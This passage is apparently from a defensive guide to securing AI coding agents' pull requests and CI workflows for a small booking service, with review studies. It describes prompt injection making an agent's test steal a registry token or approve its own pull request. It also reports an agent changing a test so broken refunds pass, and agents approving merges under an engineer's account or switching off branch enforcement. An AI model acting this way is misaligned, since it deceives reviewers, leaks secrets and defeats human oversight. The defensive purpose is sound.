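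A data migration, a script that changes how the database stores its records, can make reverting harmful. The agent's fix might move cancellations into a new "status" column and delete the old one. The previous version of the code expects the deleted column, so restoring that version could break the whole booking page. The usual remedy is to split the change into two pull requests. The first adds and fills the new column, and the second deletes the old one weeks later, once nobody expects to revert the first. A reviewer can insist on this split before approving the first pull request.

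A revert also doesn't undo a disclosure, so if the agent commits the registry token, the company still has to revoke it. Closing the pull request without merging doesn't help either, because GitHub keeps a pull request's commits even after someone deletes the branch. In a public repository, the company should assume somebody has copied the commits.

A pull request can have effects before it is merged. When auto-fix is on, Claude may answer reviewers' comments from the user's GitHub account. Anthropic warns that these replies could trigger tools such as Atlantis or Terraform Cloud, which can change servers in response to a comment on a pull request. The servers would then change before the code was approved, and there would be no merged commit to revert. Anthropic suggests considering turning auto-fix off in repositories that use such tools. The booking service can use auto-fix because it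 deploys only from "main", but its team would have to reconsider if they let a comment start a deployment.

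## Deciding when automated workflows run the agent's code

Rules for "main" don't stop the agent's code from running before it is merged. When the agent pushes a commit or someone opens a pull request, GitHub can start a workflow that downloads the new code to another machine and runs it. The agent's network setting doesn't apply on that machine, and the workflow may have access to credentials that the company kept out of the sandbox.

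Suppose a prompt injection leads the agent to add a line to a test file that collects any tokens it finds and sends them to an attacker's server. In an offline Codex sandbox, the line achieves nothing because Codex has removed the registry token and closed the network. The test workflow then runs the same line with the token present and the internet open. The attacker keeps the token even if Ben rejects the pull request an hour later.

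An honest mistake can do damage in the same way. The agent might write a test that begins by emptying the bookings table. This is harmless on a test database, but it would delete real bookings if the workflow had the live database's address.

### Copilot's wait for approval

When Copilot opens a pull request or pushes changes, GitHub runs no Actions workflows until a person presses "Approve and run workflows". GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, published on 13 March 2026, compares Copilot to an outside contributor in an open-source project. GitHub requires approval because workflows may have access to tokens, secrets or repository permissions. It also relies on this step to keep a chain of automations from starting workflows.

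The March post announced a setting that lets a repository's administrators remove the wait for approval. GitHub added it because the wait delays the test results that show whether Copilot's code works. Approval is still required by default, and GitHub warns that without it, unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or reach its Actions secrets.

Copilot can run many tests in its own sandbox, but fixing a problem that appears only in the workflow takes another push and, according to GitHub, another approval by default. If the cancellation fix takes four pushes and someone needs 30 minutes to notice each one, the wait adds two hours. Removing the approval requirement is reasonable for a public library whose tests use no secrets and whose workflows can only read the code. But the setting covers the whole repository, so one workflow with a valuable secret is a good reason to keep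 the requirement.

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says the approver should inspect the proposed changes before pressing the button, especially any in `.github/workflows/`. An edit in that folder can change which secrets a job receives and what it does with them. The approver should also read any changes to test files, build scripts and package dependencies, because an unchanged workflow still runs whatever the agent has put in the tests and scripts, and a newly added package can run code during installation. This takes less time than a full review, because the approver only has to judge whether the code is safe to run and can check whether it is correct later.

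GitHub requires only write access to start the workflows, so Ana can probably start them on work she requested herself. The rule against approving her own request applies to the merge.

Approving a workflow run may give Copilot's code more access than it would give an outside contributor's. Outsiders normally work in a fork, a separate copy of the repository under their own account. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that an ordinary pull-request workflow gives code from a fork a read-only token and no other secrets. Copilot pushes to a branch in the company's own repository, and GitHub's warning implies that code on that branch can get both write access and secrets.

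### Agents that work under a developer's name

Claude Code on the web pushes with the GitHub access of the developer who connected it. GitHub (2026) noted on 18 June that every user with write access can trigger workflows by default. When Ana's session pushes the cancellation fix to an open pull request, GitHub should therefore start the tests at once, as if Ana had written the code. With auto-fix on, Claude Code can push more commits and start more runs while she is away.

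GitHub says that workflows wait for approval on pull requests from Copilot and from its own Actions bot. It is unconfirmed whether they also wait on pull requests from Codex or Jules, so it is safer to assume they don't until a trial shows otherwise. A customer can test this with a harmless workflow in a throwaway repository, since an approval button appears in the pull request if GitHub has held the run. The risk is somewhat smaller with Codex because the developer can read the diff before opening the pull request.

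Customers can also run Claude and Codex inside GitHub after enabling them in the repository's settings, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub enables multi-agent AI coding inside repository workflows* (2026). Agents started there may work under a different identity from those started on Anthropic's and OpenAI's own sites, so the company would need to test each separately.

GitHub's workflow execution protections are a partial substitute for the wait. GitHub introduced them as a preview in June and has since made them generally available. Administrators write actor rules to limit who can trigger workflows and event rules to limit which events can trigger them. GitHub checks these rules before a run begins. In "evaluate" mode, administrators can see which runs a rule would block before they enforce it.

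An actor rule can target Copilot or a GitHub App, but it can't distinguish Claude Code from Ana when both use her account. Blocking the account would also stop tests from running on code she wrote by hand. Giving Claude Code a separate account would solve this, but it would reopen the gap in merge approvals.

GitHub also holds some suspicious workflow runs until a repository owner approves them, as TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* reports. These holds may catch a crude attack, but the company shouldn't expect them to catch a test that empties the wrong database.

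The booking service has three developers and perhaps several agents, so it is better off making its test workflow safe to run on code nobody has read. It would then have some protection whichever agent made the change, and even if a hurried approver missed something.

### Which event starts the workflow

Each workflow file names the events that start it. Three of them matter most for code from an agent.

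| Event | What starts the run | Whose version of the workflow file runs | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| `push` | A commit reaches a branch | The one in that commit | The repository's token and secrets |
| `pull_request` | A pull request opens or changes | The pull request's | The same for a branch in the repository; a read-only token and no other secrets for a fork |
| `pull_request_target` | A pull request opens or changes | The default branch's | The repository's token and secrets |

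The booking service's test workflow should run on `pull_request`, and its deployment workflow should run on `push`, limited to `main`. Without that limit, a push to any branch would deploy, and Claude Code could release a half-finished cancellation fix just by pushing its work.

With `pull_request_target`, the agent can't change the workflow file that runs. GitHub designed this event for jobs such as labelling pull requests from forks, which need write access but don't need to run the fork's code. If the workflow does download and run the pull request's code, that code can access the repository's secrets even though nobody has merged it.

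Attackers look for this mistake. 三木 (2026), in *GitHubに広範なサプライチェーン攻撃 500以上の不正PRで認証情報取得に成功した例も*, described a campaign that sent more than 500 malicious pull requests from 11 March 2026, at least 475 of them within 26 hours. The security company Wiz put the success rate below 10%, and most of the targeted projects had taken precautions. A rate just under 10% would still mean nearly 50 successful attacks.

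In June, GitHub (2026) changed its standard tool for downloading code in a workflow so that it refuses the most common ways of fetching a fork's code under the `pull_request_target` event. GitHub then set December 2 as the date it would start blocking the event in public repositories unless a policy allows it (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). Neither change protects the booking service, because its repository is private and its agents push to branches in that same repository, which the download tool still accepts. The company should avoid this event for any job that runs an agent's code.

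### What the workflow's credentials allow

GitHub gives each job a temporary token for working with the repository. Houwing (2026) recounts in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* that this token could originally read and write almost everything there. GitHub made the default read-only in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories. If the booking service's repository is older, its test workflow may still run the agent's code with write permission.

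That permission could defeat the approval rule on "main". When workflows approved pull requests, their approval counted towards the required number. GitHub added a setting to prevent this in 2022, but left approval allowed by default to avoid breaking existing workflows. An injected test could therefore approve its own pull request, and Ana could merge it without Ben reviewing it. The company should turn off this permission and give the test workflow a token that can only read the code.

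A workflow file can set broader permissions than a read-only default. Under `pull_request`, the agent's version of the file runs before the file's owners have to approve it. This is another reason to deny the agent's credential permission to change workflow files, where the product offers that choice.

The deployment key needs better protection than the Actions store alone provides. The test workflow doesn't normally receive the key because the workflow file doesn't name it. But if the company stores the key for the whole repository, an agent could edit that file to request it, and the next run could then replace the live service without a merge.

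GitHub's environments can prevent this. An environment is a named place to deploy to, such as "production", with its own secrets and rules about which branches can use them. If the key is in an environment limited to "main", a job on the agent's branch won't receive it. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced changes to how GitHub evaluates these rules for pull requests, partly to reduce cases where a user's code ran unexpectedly with environment secrets. The company should check that its plan includes these rules for private repositories, then test them with a dummy key.

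The registry token is harder to withhold, since the tests can't run without the private packages. The workflow can pass it only to the installation step and delete any saved copy before the tests begin, but a package the agent has just added could still read it during installation. Masking doesn't prevent a leak through the logs, because code in a workflow can print the secret in another form, as the GitHub Security Lab warned in 2021. The company should assume that the agent's code can read the token, and should give the token permission only to download packages.

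A bad run can also affect later ones. According to Houwing, the researcher Adnan Khan showed in 2024 that a workflow with a read-only token and no secrets could still plant files in the Actions cache, which stores files such as downloaded packages for reuse. That December, attackers poisoned the cache of Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision library. The project's release workflow restored the cache and built two releases containing a cryptominer, a program that uses other people's computers to earn cryptocurrency. The attackers uploaded two more with a token that nobody had revoked. The booking service's deployment workflow should therefore download its packages again for each release, even if that adds a few minutes.

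### Preview deployments

Suppose the company now wants each pull request to have a preview deployment, a temporary copy of the website that runs the proposed code. Ben can then cancel a booking and see whether the slot becomes free. The preview can reveal faults that a diff doesn't, but it also keeps unmerged code running for days on a server that outsiders may be able to reach.

If the preview uses the live database for realistic data, a faulty fix can change real bookings before anyone approves the fix. If it has the live email settings, customers may receive confirmations for bookings that don't exist. The preview should use invented bookings, the payment provider's test system and a deployment key that can't change the live service. It should also require a login, because a backdoor in the agent's code would work as soon as the preview started.

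Copilot's wait for approval applies to GitHub Actions workflows, so it may not cover previews. Some hosting providers monitor a repository and build each new branch on their own servers. The company would need to find an approval setting at the provider or create previews only when a developer asks for one.

The table brings these choices together for the booking service, with the result of a bad change before the merge.

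| Choice | Result with a loose setting | Result with a strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| When the tests start | Immediately: a malicious test can take the registry token within minutes | After approval: it can take the token only if the approver misses it |
| The test job's token | Can write: the code can alter unprotected branches or perhaps approve its own pull request | Read-only: the code can still copy the repository and send it out |
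| What starts a deployment | A push to any branch: the bad change goes live | A push to "main": the bad change has to pass the merge gate first |
| Where the deployment key is | In the repository's secrets: an edited workflow can replace the live service | In an environment limited to "main": the edited workflow gets no key |
| What data the preview uses | Live bookings: customers can lose reservations | Invented bookings: only the preview breaks |
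| Who can edit workflow files | The agent: its own steps and permissions apply in the next run | Developers only: GitHub rejects the agent's push |

Once the strict settings are in place, their only major drawback is the wait for approval. A company that can't tolerate the wait should tighten the other five before removing it.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows instead runs the agent inside CI and delays all its writes. It became generally available for every repository on github.com on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). Maintainers describe a job in plain English, such as investigating failed tests, and the tool turns the description into an ordinary Actions workflow.

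GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the design assumes the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. On an ordinary Actions machine, all the steps share the same level of trust, so an agent could find another tool's credentials in a file and contact any server. Agentic Workflows separates the work into parts with different permissions:

1. The agent runs in its own container with read-only access to GitHub. Its model key and the credentials for its tools stay in other containers.
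2. A firewall checks its internet requests, a gateway connects it to MCP servers, and a proxy adds the key to its requests to the language model.
3. When the agent wants to open a pull request or post a comment, a "safe outputs" server stores the proposal. Nothing on GitHub changes yet.
4. After the agent has finished, fixed checks remove forbidden actions, unwanted content and secrets. A separate job also scans the proposed changes for threats, as GitHub (2026) described at the June preview.
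5. Another job, with its own write permission, carries out what remains.

The agent still needs compilers and project files, so GitHub lets it read the machine's files but covers selected folders with empty ones. GitHub says the separation between containers holds even if an attacker runs arbitrary code inside the agent's container. This is GitHub's description of its own design, but the design doesn't depend on the model behaving well.

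The booking service could use this for a nightly job that investigates failed tests and opens at most one pull request. If a prompt injection made the agent try to comment on every issue, the checks would discard the comments, because the workflow doesn't allow comments. Copilot, by contrast, pushes commits to the repository while it is still working.

The agent can still publish harmful content in a permitted form. Its one pull request could contain a backdoor, and if the workflow allowed comments, a comment could include private code that doesn't look like a password. GitLost exposed a similar weakness when an agent that could read a private repository responded to a request in a public one. The checks are effective at limiting the number and kind of outputs but much less effective at evaluating their meaning. The threat scan may help, though a backdoor written to deceive a human reviewer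 could also get past the scan.

A workflow's configuration can also weaken the design. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. If the booking service gave the agent's job direct write permission to save time, the agent might be able to change the repository without the safe-outputs step.

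A similar-looking feature in GitHub Issues offers less protection. Since July, customers have been able to hold an agent's proposed changes to issues until a person approves them. GitHub (2026) calls these approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can apply the changes directly.

Agentic Workflows controls the agent's run but not what happens when another workflow runs the agent's proposed code. The agent's pull requests normally come from GitHub's Actions bot, and until June 2026 these couldn't start CI workflows, so people could accidentally merge them untested. GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) announced that these workflows can run but require approval, as with Copilot's pull requests. Once someone approves the run, the agent's code has whatever access the test workflow gives it,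 so the booking service still needs the read-only token and the restricted deployment key.

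## Reviewing the agent's pull requests

A read-only token and a restricted deployment key limit what the agent's code can do before the merge. After the merge, the cancellation fix runs with the live service's access, so it matters whether the person who approved it had looked at it. GitHub can require an approval, but it can't verify that Ben studied the diff before giving it.

Researchers have measured how often people review agents' pull requests and which faults get through. Most of their data comes from public projects, which don't show whether someone read the code without commenting. A comment doesn't prove that its author read the code either, so the figures are only a rough guide to how carefully people review it.

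### How many merges go unreviewed

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) draws on the pull-request histories of 2,860 public GitHub repositories up to February 2026. Each repository had at least ten stars and had received pull requests from both agents and people. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, while the share for people's pull requests stayed near 14% throughout.

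A minority of projects accounted for most of the unreviewed merges. In May 2025, 34% of the projects with agent pull requests merged all of them without review, but by February 2026 only 13% did. The median project reviewed nearly all of its agent pull requests every month.

However, the study counts a comment from the developer who started the agent as human review. The table shows who took part, averaged across projects over the whole period. The first row is well above 12% because the averages include the early months and give small projects the same weight as large ones.

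| People who took part in the review | Agents' merged pull requests | People's merged pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

About a quarter of the agents' pull requests had a reviewer other than the developer responsible for them, compared with nearly half of the pull requests written by people. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the developer who started the agent counts as a second reviewer if the agent is the author, but is checking their own work if the agent is a tool. The second reading seems more accurate for the cancellation fix, because if Ana misunderstood the bug when she described it to the agent, she will probably misjudge the fix for the same reason.

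Projects also review some kinds of change much less than others. Projects that merged some work without review did so for 69% of agents' test changes, 41% of agents' refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% of agents' bug fixes. The rates for people's changes ranged only from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects skip reviewing changes they consider low-risk.

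Skipping test changes is riskier than it looks. Suppose the cancellation fix breaks refunds and a refund test fails. The agent could repair the code, or it could change the test to expect the wrong amount. If it changes the test, a reviewer who skips the test files will see that the required check passed, even though refunds are broken.

The median time from opening to merging an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026. For people's pull requests it rose from about five hours to eight. These times include waiting, so they don't measure how long anyone spent reading. A Codex user may also have read the diff before opening the pull request.

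Projects may review more pull requests while each reviewer pays less attention. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

### Why another study found no review for 61.4%

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review, by a human or an AI, for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. Many of the others had only AI reviewers, so about 84% had no human reviewer. Later papers, including *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), mistakenly cite 61.4% as the share without human review.

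The two studies differ in several ways that affect the result.

| | Duma and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2024 to July 2025 | Mainly May 2025 to February 2026 |
| Projects | At least 100 stars | At least ten stars, with pull requests from both agents and people |
| Outcome | Merged, rejected or still open | Merged only |
| Meaning of "no review" | No review by a person or an AI system | No review by a person |
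| Agents | Five, without Jules | Ten, including Jules |

The dates probably explain much of the gap. Agarwal and colleagues also found that most agent merges in mid-2025 had no human review. Including pull requests that never merged may widen the gap, since a maintainer can close or ignore an unwanted one without comment.

A few very active projects also dominate the older sample. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the sample's 33,596 pull requests came from 22 repositories, one of which supplied 8,913. A project that large can change the overall percentage a great deal by not reviewing its agent's work.

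For a fairer comparison, Duma and colleagues looked at repositories where they had pull requests from both agents and people. In those repositories, 28.9% of agents' pull requests had no review of any kind, compared with 34.5% of people's. Their counts imply that a person reviewed about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of people's. In the remaining repositories, about 74% of agents' pull requests had no review. The overall figure of 61.4% therefore depends heavily on which projects used agents, and it isn't evidence that maintainers neglect agents' pull requests they would have reviewed if a person had written them.

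Most research on what reviewers let through also relies on the curated AIDev sample behind that figure. The sample provides little evidence about private companies and none about Jules or any agent released after July 2025.

### What counts as a review

Even when a person took part in the review, the record may contain little evaluation. In the repositories that both groups used, 25.9% of people's review comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI system, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with 1.6% of their comments on people's work. The remaining comments include detailed criticism, but also comments such as "thanks", which Duma and colleagues put in the same category.

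Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, checked 364 merged agent pull requests by hand. In 79.1% of them, they found no reviewer feedback that led to a revision and no correction by a reviewer. In 56 (15.4%), a reviewer either prompted a revision or changed the code directly. The rest were unclear. Copilot and Cognition's Devin accounted for 54 of these 56 cases, while Codex had one among its 167 merged pull requests.

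Some of the pull requests in the 79.1% may have been right the first time, so the figure doesn't show that nobody read them. The difference between agents also reflects how people use them. People correct Copilot's draft pull requests in public, while a Codex user can ask for corrections before opening a pull request.

Private companies are harder to study, but in *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) describes his own startup, which, with three engineers, is about the size of the booking service. From 3 October 2026, every merge into its main branch, except those by automated dependency updaters, had passing tests and an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of those 263 merges (27%), the only approval came from an AI agent using the technical lead's account.

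The company deliberately set up a routine in which an agent reviewed a change, confirmed that the tests had passed and approved it under the lead's name. Sometimes the lead made the decision himself, and sometimes he left it to the agent. He kept no record of which, and GitHub's records look the same either way.

Evidence from one company doesn't establish how common this is, and the company's agents ran on developers' own computers rather than in a vendor's cloud. But its experience is a reason for the booking service to limit Claude Code's review tasks to comments. Manji also recommends recording who made each decision separately from which account submitted it, and denying agents' credentials access to the controls that restrict the agents. Before October, agents at his company had switched off branch enforcement around individual merges.

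### Do reviewers catch security problems?

If reviewers judge risk well, they should spend more time on security changes. Siddiq and colleagues identified 1,293 security-related pull requests in AIDev's curated sample, or 3.85% of the total. These included vulnerability fixes, new login features and updates to insecure dependencies. Maintainers merged 61.5% of the ones they closed, compared with 77.3% of other agent pull requests. The security-related ones took a median of 3.9 hours to close, compared with less than seven minutes for the others, and received an average of 2.5 comments, compared with 1.0.

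Most of the difference in merge rates disappears after accounting for the size of the pull requests, so caution about security explains less of it than it appears to. To account for size, the study divided the pull requests into three groups by description length, a crude measure of how much the change involved.

| Length of description | Security-related, merged | Other, merged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
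| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |

Three-quarters of the closed security-related pull requests were in the group with the longest descriptions, which lowered their overall merge rate. Within that group, they also took longer to close than other pull requests, with a median of 16.5 hours compared with 5.7. In the two groups with shorter descriptions, maintainers closed security-related and other pull requests alike within minutes. Such a quick decision may be fine for a simple dependency update, but a one-line change to a login check also has a short description and can expose every account.

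Maintainers also merged agents' security-related pull requests less often than people's in the same repositories. The merge rate was 79.2% for people, 17.7 percentage points higher than for agents. The gap could reflect distrust of agents or worse code from them. It could also reflect agents' changes being larger, because the comparison doesn't adjust for size.

A longer review may still miss the problem. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) searched the same collection with different terms and found 675 security-related pull requests. They scanned the code before and after each one with Semgrep, a static-analysis tool that searches code for known patterns of weakness without running it. In 104 cases (15.4%), the change introduced at least one new warning.

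The most common warning, at 36.2% of the total, was for inefficient regular expressions. A regular expression is a pattern for searching text, and a badly written one can take so long on some inputs that the service stops responding. Nearly all of these warnings came from Copilot pull requests that maintainers rejected, so the percentage is weak evidence of what reached users. Other recurring weaknesses included command injection, where a user's input can run commands on the server, and path traversal, where it can open files outside the intended folder.

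More worryingly, their breakdown by outcome implies that 51 of the 354 merged pull requests (14.4%) had new warnings, compared with 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13.2%). Maintainers therefore merged changes with security warnings about as often as changes without them. Rabbi and colleagues found that rejections often had other causes, such as inactivity or missing tests. Some of the warnings may be false alarms, and maintainers may have recognised them as such. But an automated tool found these warnings in work meant to improve security, so running such a tool before the merge would at least have shown them to the reviewer.

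### Faults after the merge

Another way to judge review is to look at later changes to the project. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues, which found that 22.7% of the static-analysis issues agents had introduced were still in the latest version of the code. This is a share of issues, not of pull requests, and some of the issues may be minor style problems that a project can reasonably leave alone. The figure comes without a comparable one for people's code, so it doesn't show whether agents leave more issues behind.

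Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later fixes that changed some of the same files within 30 days after an agent's pull request was merged, and found one for 22.9% of merges. Many of these fixes were unrelated to the original change. After people and a language model checked whether each fix repaired something the agent's pull request had introduced, the share fell to 4.5%.

Over the same period, a verified fix followed 3.7% of agents' merges and 2.3% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for an agent's merge as for a person's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The difference is probably real, but it amounts to only about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merges.

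These numbers include only fixes for faults that somebody noticed. A neglected project could have a low rate because nobody was looking, and a well-hidden backdoor wouldn't be counted. Half of the fixes arrived within a week, which suggests that many of the faults showed up quickly in use or testing. The same agent opened 69.6% of the fixing pull requests, so if Ben misses a mistake, he will probably have to review another agent pull request to fix it.

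Newer data suggests otherwise. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people, in Python projects up to November 2025. The agents' pull requests were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. The paper covers later work than the earlier study, in Python only, and counts commits that introduced bugs rather than fixes within 30 days. Together, the two studies don't settle whether agents' merged code is worse than people's, but they suggest that any average difference is modest.

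The most reassuring evidence comes from *The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026), which studied 4,762 agent pull requests that popular Python projects had merged or rejected without comment. For 98.53% of them, Semgrep reported the same number of vulnerabilities before and after the change. This could mean that maintainers skip discussion only when a change is safe, which would be sensible.

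That conclusion depends on what the number measures. If the cancellation fix removed one vulnerability and added another, the net change would be zero. The researchers found that these pull requests introduced 48 types of weakness and fixed 49, so some changes did both. Codex accounted for 4,557 of the 4,762, so the result mostly describes one product in 2025.

The figure is compatible with the 15.4% from Rabbi and colleagues, who counted every new warning even when the same change removed another. Their sample also contained only security-related work, which is more likely to touch code where a vulnerability can arise. Most of the silent pull requests probably did other kinds of work.

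Silent pull requests had a clearer effect on general code quality. In Hasan and colleagues' sample, 30.6% increased the number of quality warnings and 9.7% reduced it. A measure of how many paths run through the code rose in 36.9% and fell in 3.2%. One such increase may not matter, but over hundreds of merges they make the project harder to change and later pull requests harder to review. Merged and rejected changes were similar on all these measures, so the maintainers must have decided on some other basis.

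### Copilot's automated checks

Copilot runs several built-in checks on its own work before it hands over a pull request, and tries to fix what they find. Each check can help Ben with the cancellation fix, but each also has an obvious gap.

| Check | What it can find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, GitHub's static-analysis tool | Known patterns of insecure code, such as a customer's text going straight into a database command | A refund to the wrong customer |
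| Dependency advisories | New packages with reported malware or serious vulnerabilities | A malicious package that nobody has reported yet |
| Secret scanning | Keys and tokens in recognisable formats | Real customers' names in a test file |
| Copilot code review | Problems that a second AI system notices in the diff | A company rule that nobody wrote down |

The first three rely on existing patterns or lists, so they handle familiar problems well. They are also easy to repeat, whereas Ben may not look for insecure database commands in his tenth review of the week. But they can't determine whether the booking service should free a cancelled slot immediately or wait until the refund succeeds. They might also miss an attacker's backdoor that matches no known pattern, such as a plausible-looking exception to a payment rule.

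Pull requests from Codex, Jules and Claude Code don't go through Copilot's checks. If the company uses those products, it should run similar checks in its own test workflow, where they cover every pull request, including the ones people write.

AI review is more flexible than the other checks but less predictable. In 2025, bots reviewed 20.1% of agents' pull requests in popular projects and 10.0% of people's, according to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). In a sample of 3,109 pull requests, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI and 68.4% of those reviewed only by humans. The gap doesn't prove that AI review leads to worse results, because maintainers may ignore the pull requests they don't want, leaving the bot as the only reviewer.

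The same paper rated the comments in 98 unsuccessful pull requests that only AI systems had reviewed. In 60.2% of these, at most 30% of the review was what the paper calls signal, roughly meaning feedback that someone could act on. The average share of signal was below 60% for 12 of the 13 AI reviewers. Successful pull requests might have received better comments, but a person who has to sort through many useless warnings may start to ignore the useful ones.

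A second AI system might also repeat the first one's mistake. If the issue says to refund "the booking" and one customer has two bookings, both systems could misinterpret it in the same way. Manji notes that GitHub's Copilot reviewer can now submit approvals that count towards a repository's required number. The booking service should make sure these approvals can't replace the one it expects from a person. Otherwise Ana could merge a fix that one AI system wrote and another approved, without any person having read it.

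### What Ben still has to judge

Ben should begin with the customer's problem and decide what a correct fix would do before he reads the agent's summary. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews research linking the descriptions agents write to whether projects merge their changes. A good description can help a reviewer, but a confident one can make a weak change look finished.

The reviewer should then read the changes to the tests. If the agent has deleted a test or altered an expected result, the pull request should include the reason. If the agent has added a test, the reviewer can check whether it fails on the old code, because a test that passes with and without the fix doesn't show that the bug is gone.

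Next, Ben can look for changes that the request doesn't explain. A fix to the booking calendar shouldn't normally need a new package, a different login rule or an edit to the deployment workflow. Some of these changes may be harmless tidying, but he can ask for them in a separate pull request so that the fix is easier to understand and revert.

Some of the most important checks depend on information that isn't in the diff. At Manji's company, both engineers who answered his survey said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside it. For the cancellation fix, that could be the payment provider's refund rules or a promise the company has made to customers. Ben can also use the preview to request a refund twice and see what happens. Two answers are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the limits of the automated tools, which also work mainly from the code.

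Small pull requests are easier to review. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within a repository, a merge with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a verified fix. This doesn't prove that splitting a change prevents faults, because difficult jobs tend to need more commits. But splitting a change takes little effort when an agent does the work, and a reviewer has fewer places to miss something in a 50-line change than in a 1,000-line one.

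Repository records can't show how well a person reviews an agent's pull requests because, as *Plausible Is Not Enough* points out, they offer little insight into how individual reviewers assess AI-written changes. A controlled experiment could give reviewers pull requests with known faults and count how many they catch, with and without an agent's summary or an AI review. That would measure review quality much more directly than merge rates do.

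### The booking service's review load

Agents can produce changes faster than a small team can carefully review them. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* describes this imbalance as growing. Many of the articles and forum threads that Agarwal and colleagues analysed contain the same complaint, though these are practitioners' opinions rather than measurements of workload.

Suppose the booking service merges 24 agent pull requests a week and each takes 15 minutes to review. Reviewing all of them takes six hours, or two hours for each of the three developers. The table shows what happens if the company reviews fewer of them or merges more. The 50% and 12% review rates are roughly the earlier and later figures for agents in public projects.

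| Merges per week | Share merged without a real review | Review time per week | Unread changes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0% | 6 hours | 0 |
| 24 | 12% | 5.3 hours | About 150 |
| 24 | 50% | 3 hours | About 620 |
| 48 | 0% | 12 hours | 0 |
| 48 | 12% | 10.6 hours | About 300 |

At 24 merges a week, skipping 12% of the reviews saves only about 43 minutes a week, while about 150 unread changes reach customers each year. For a company that deploys every merge, that is too little time to justify the risk. Because the branch rules require an approval, these changes would still appear in GitHub as approved, so the company would have to look for other signs of empty reviews, such as approvals within a minute of the request.

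Six hours is probably too low, because rejected pull requests need attention too. If the company merged 77% of what it reviewed, as public projects did with agents' non-security work, it would have to review about 31 pull requests to merge 24, which would take nearly eight hours at 15 minutes each. AI-written code also takes more rounds to review. Zhong and colleagues found 11.8% more rounds in an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). If review time rose in proportion, the weekly total would be between eight and nine hours.

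Reviewing agents' pull requests is worthwhile only if the agents save more time than the reviews take. An agent that turns a four-hour job into a 15-minute review clearly helps. One that opens ten pull requests for small improvements nobody asked for uses two and a half hours of review time, and the company may gain little from them. This is easy to overlook because a developer can start another task in a few seconds, while a colleague has to review the result later in the week.

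The company can also divide its time unevenly. If eight of the 24 changes only correct wording or documentation, five minutes each may be enough, which leaves 20 minutes for each of the other 16 within the same six hours. Changes to bookings, payments, logins, the database or tests belong in the longer group even when the diff is short.

If the volume doubles, the developers have to find another six hours or halve the time they spend on each change. It would be safer to limit how many agent pull requests can wait for review at once, perhaps to two per developer. When six are waiting, nobody starts another agent task until someone has finished a review. Some useful work will start later, but Ben will have less reason to approve the cancellation fix without reading it.

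## Testing the limits and handling failures

Ben's review is only one of several limits, and the company has so far trusted vendors' documentation for most of the others. Documentation can be out of date, as Anthropic's two descriptions of its push limit suggest, and a colleague can change a setting without telling anyone. An acceptance test, a set of checks that a system must pass before people rely on it, shows whether the limits work in the company's own account.

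### An acceptance test for the booking service

Ana needs a disposable repository with nothing valuable in it. She creates a private one in the company's GitHub organisation, so that the same plan and organisation-wide settings apply, and copies the booking service's branch rules and agent settings into it. She then adds a text file, a made-up deployment key and two harmless workflows. One prints a line when a pull request opens, and the other, which stands in for the real deployment, prints a line on every push to "main".

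The table gives the checks for Copilot with its firewall on. The expected results follow from the protections that GitHub documents.

| Check | Expected result | What a different result probably means |
|---|---|---|
| Ana asks the agent to fetch a harmless public page outside the allowlist | The request fails, and a warning appears in the pull request | The firewall is off, an allowlist entry covers the page, or the agent used a tool outside the firewall |
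| She saves the made-up key in the Actions store and asks the agent how long the variable of that name is | The variable doesn't exist | The key is also in the Agents store, perhaps shared by the organisation |
| She asks the agent to add a line to the text file directly on "main" | "main" doesn't change | The agent has a broader credential than GitHub describes, and no branch rule stopped it |
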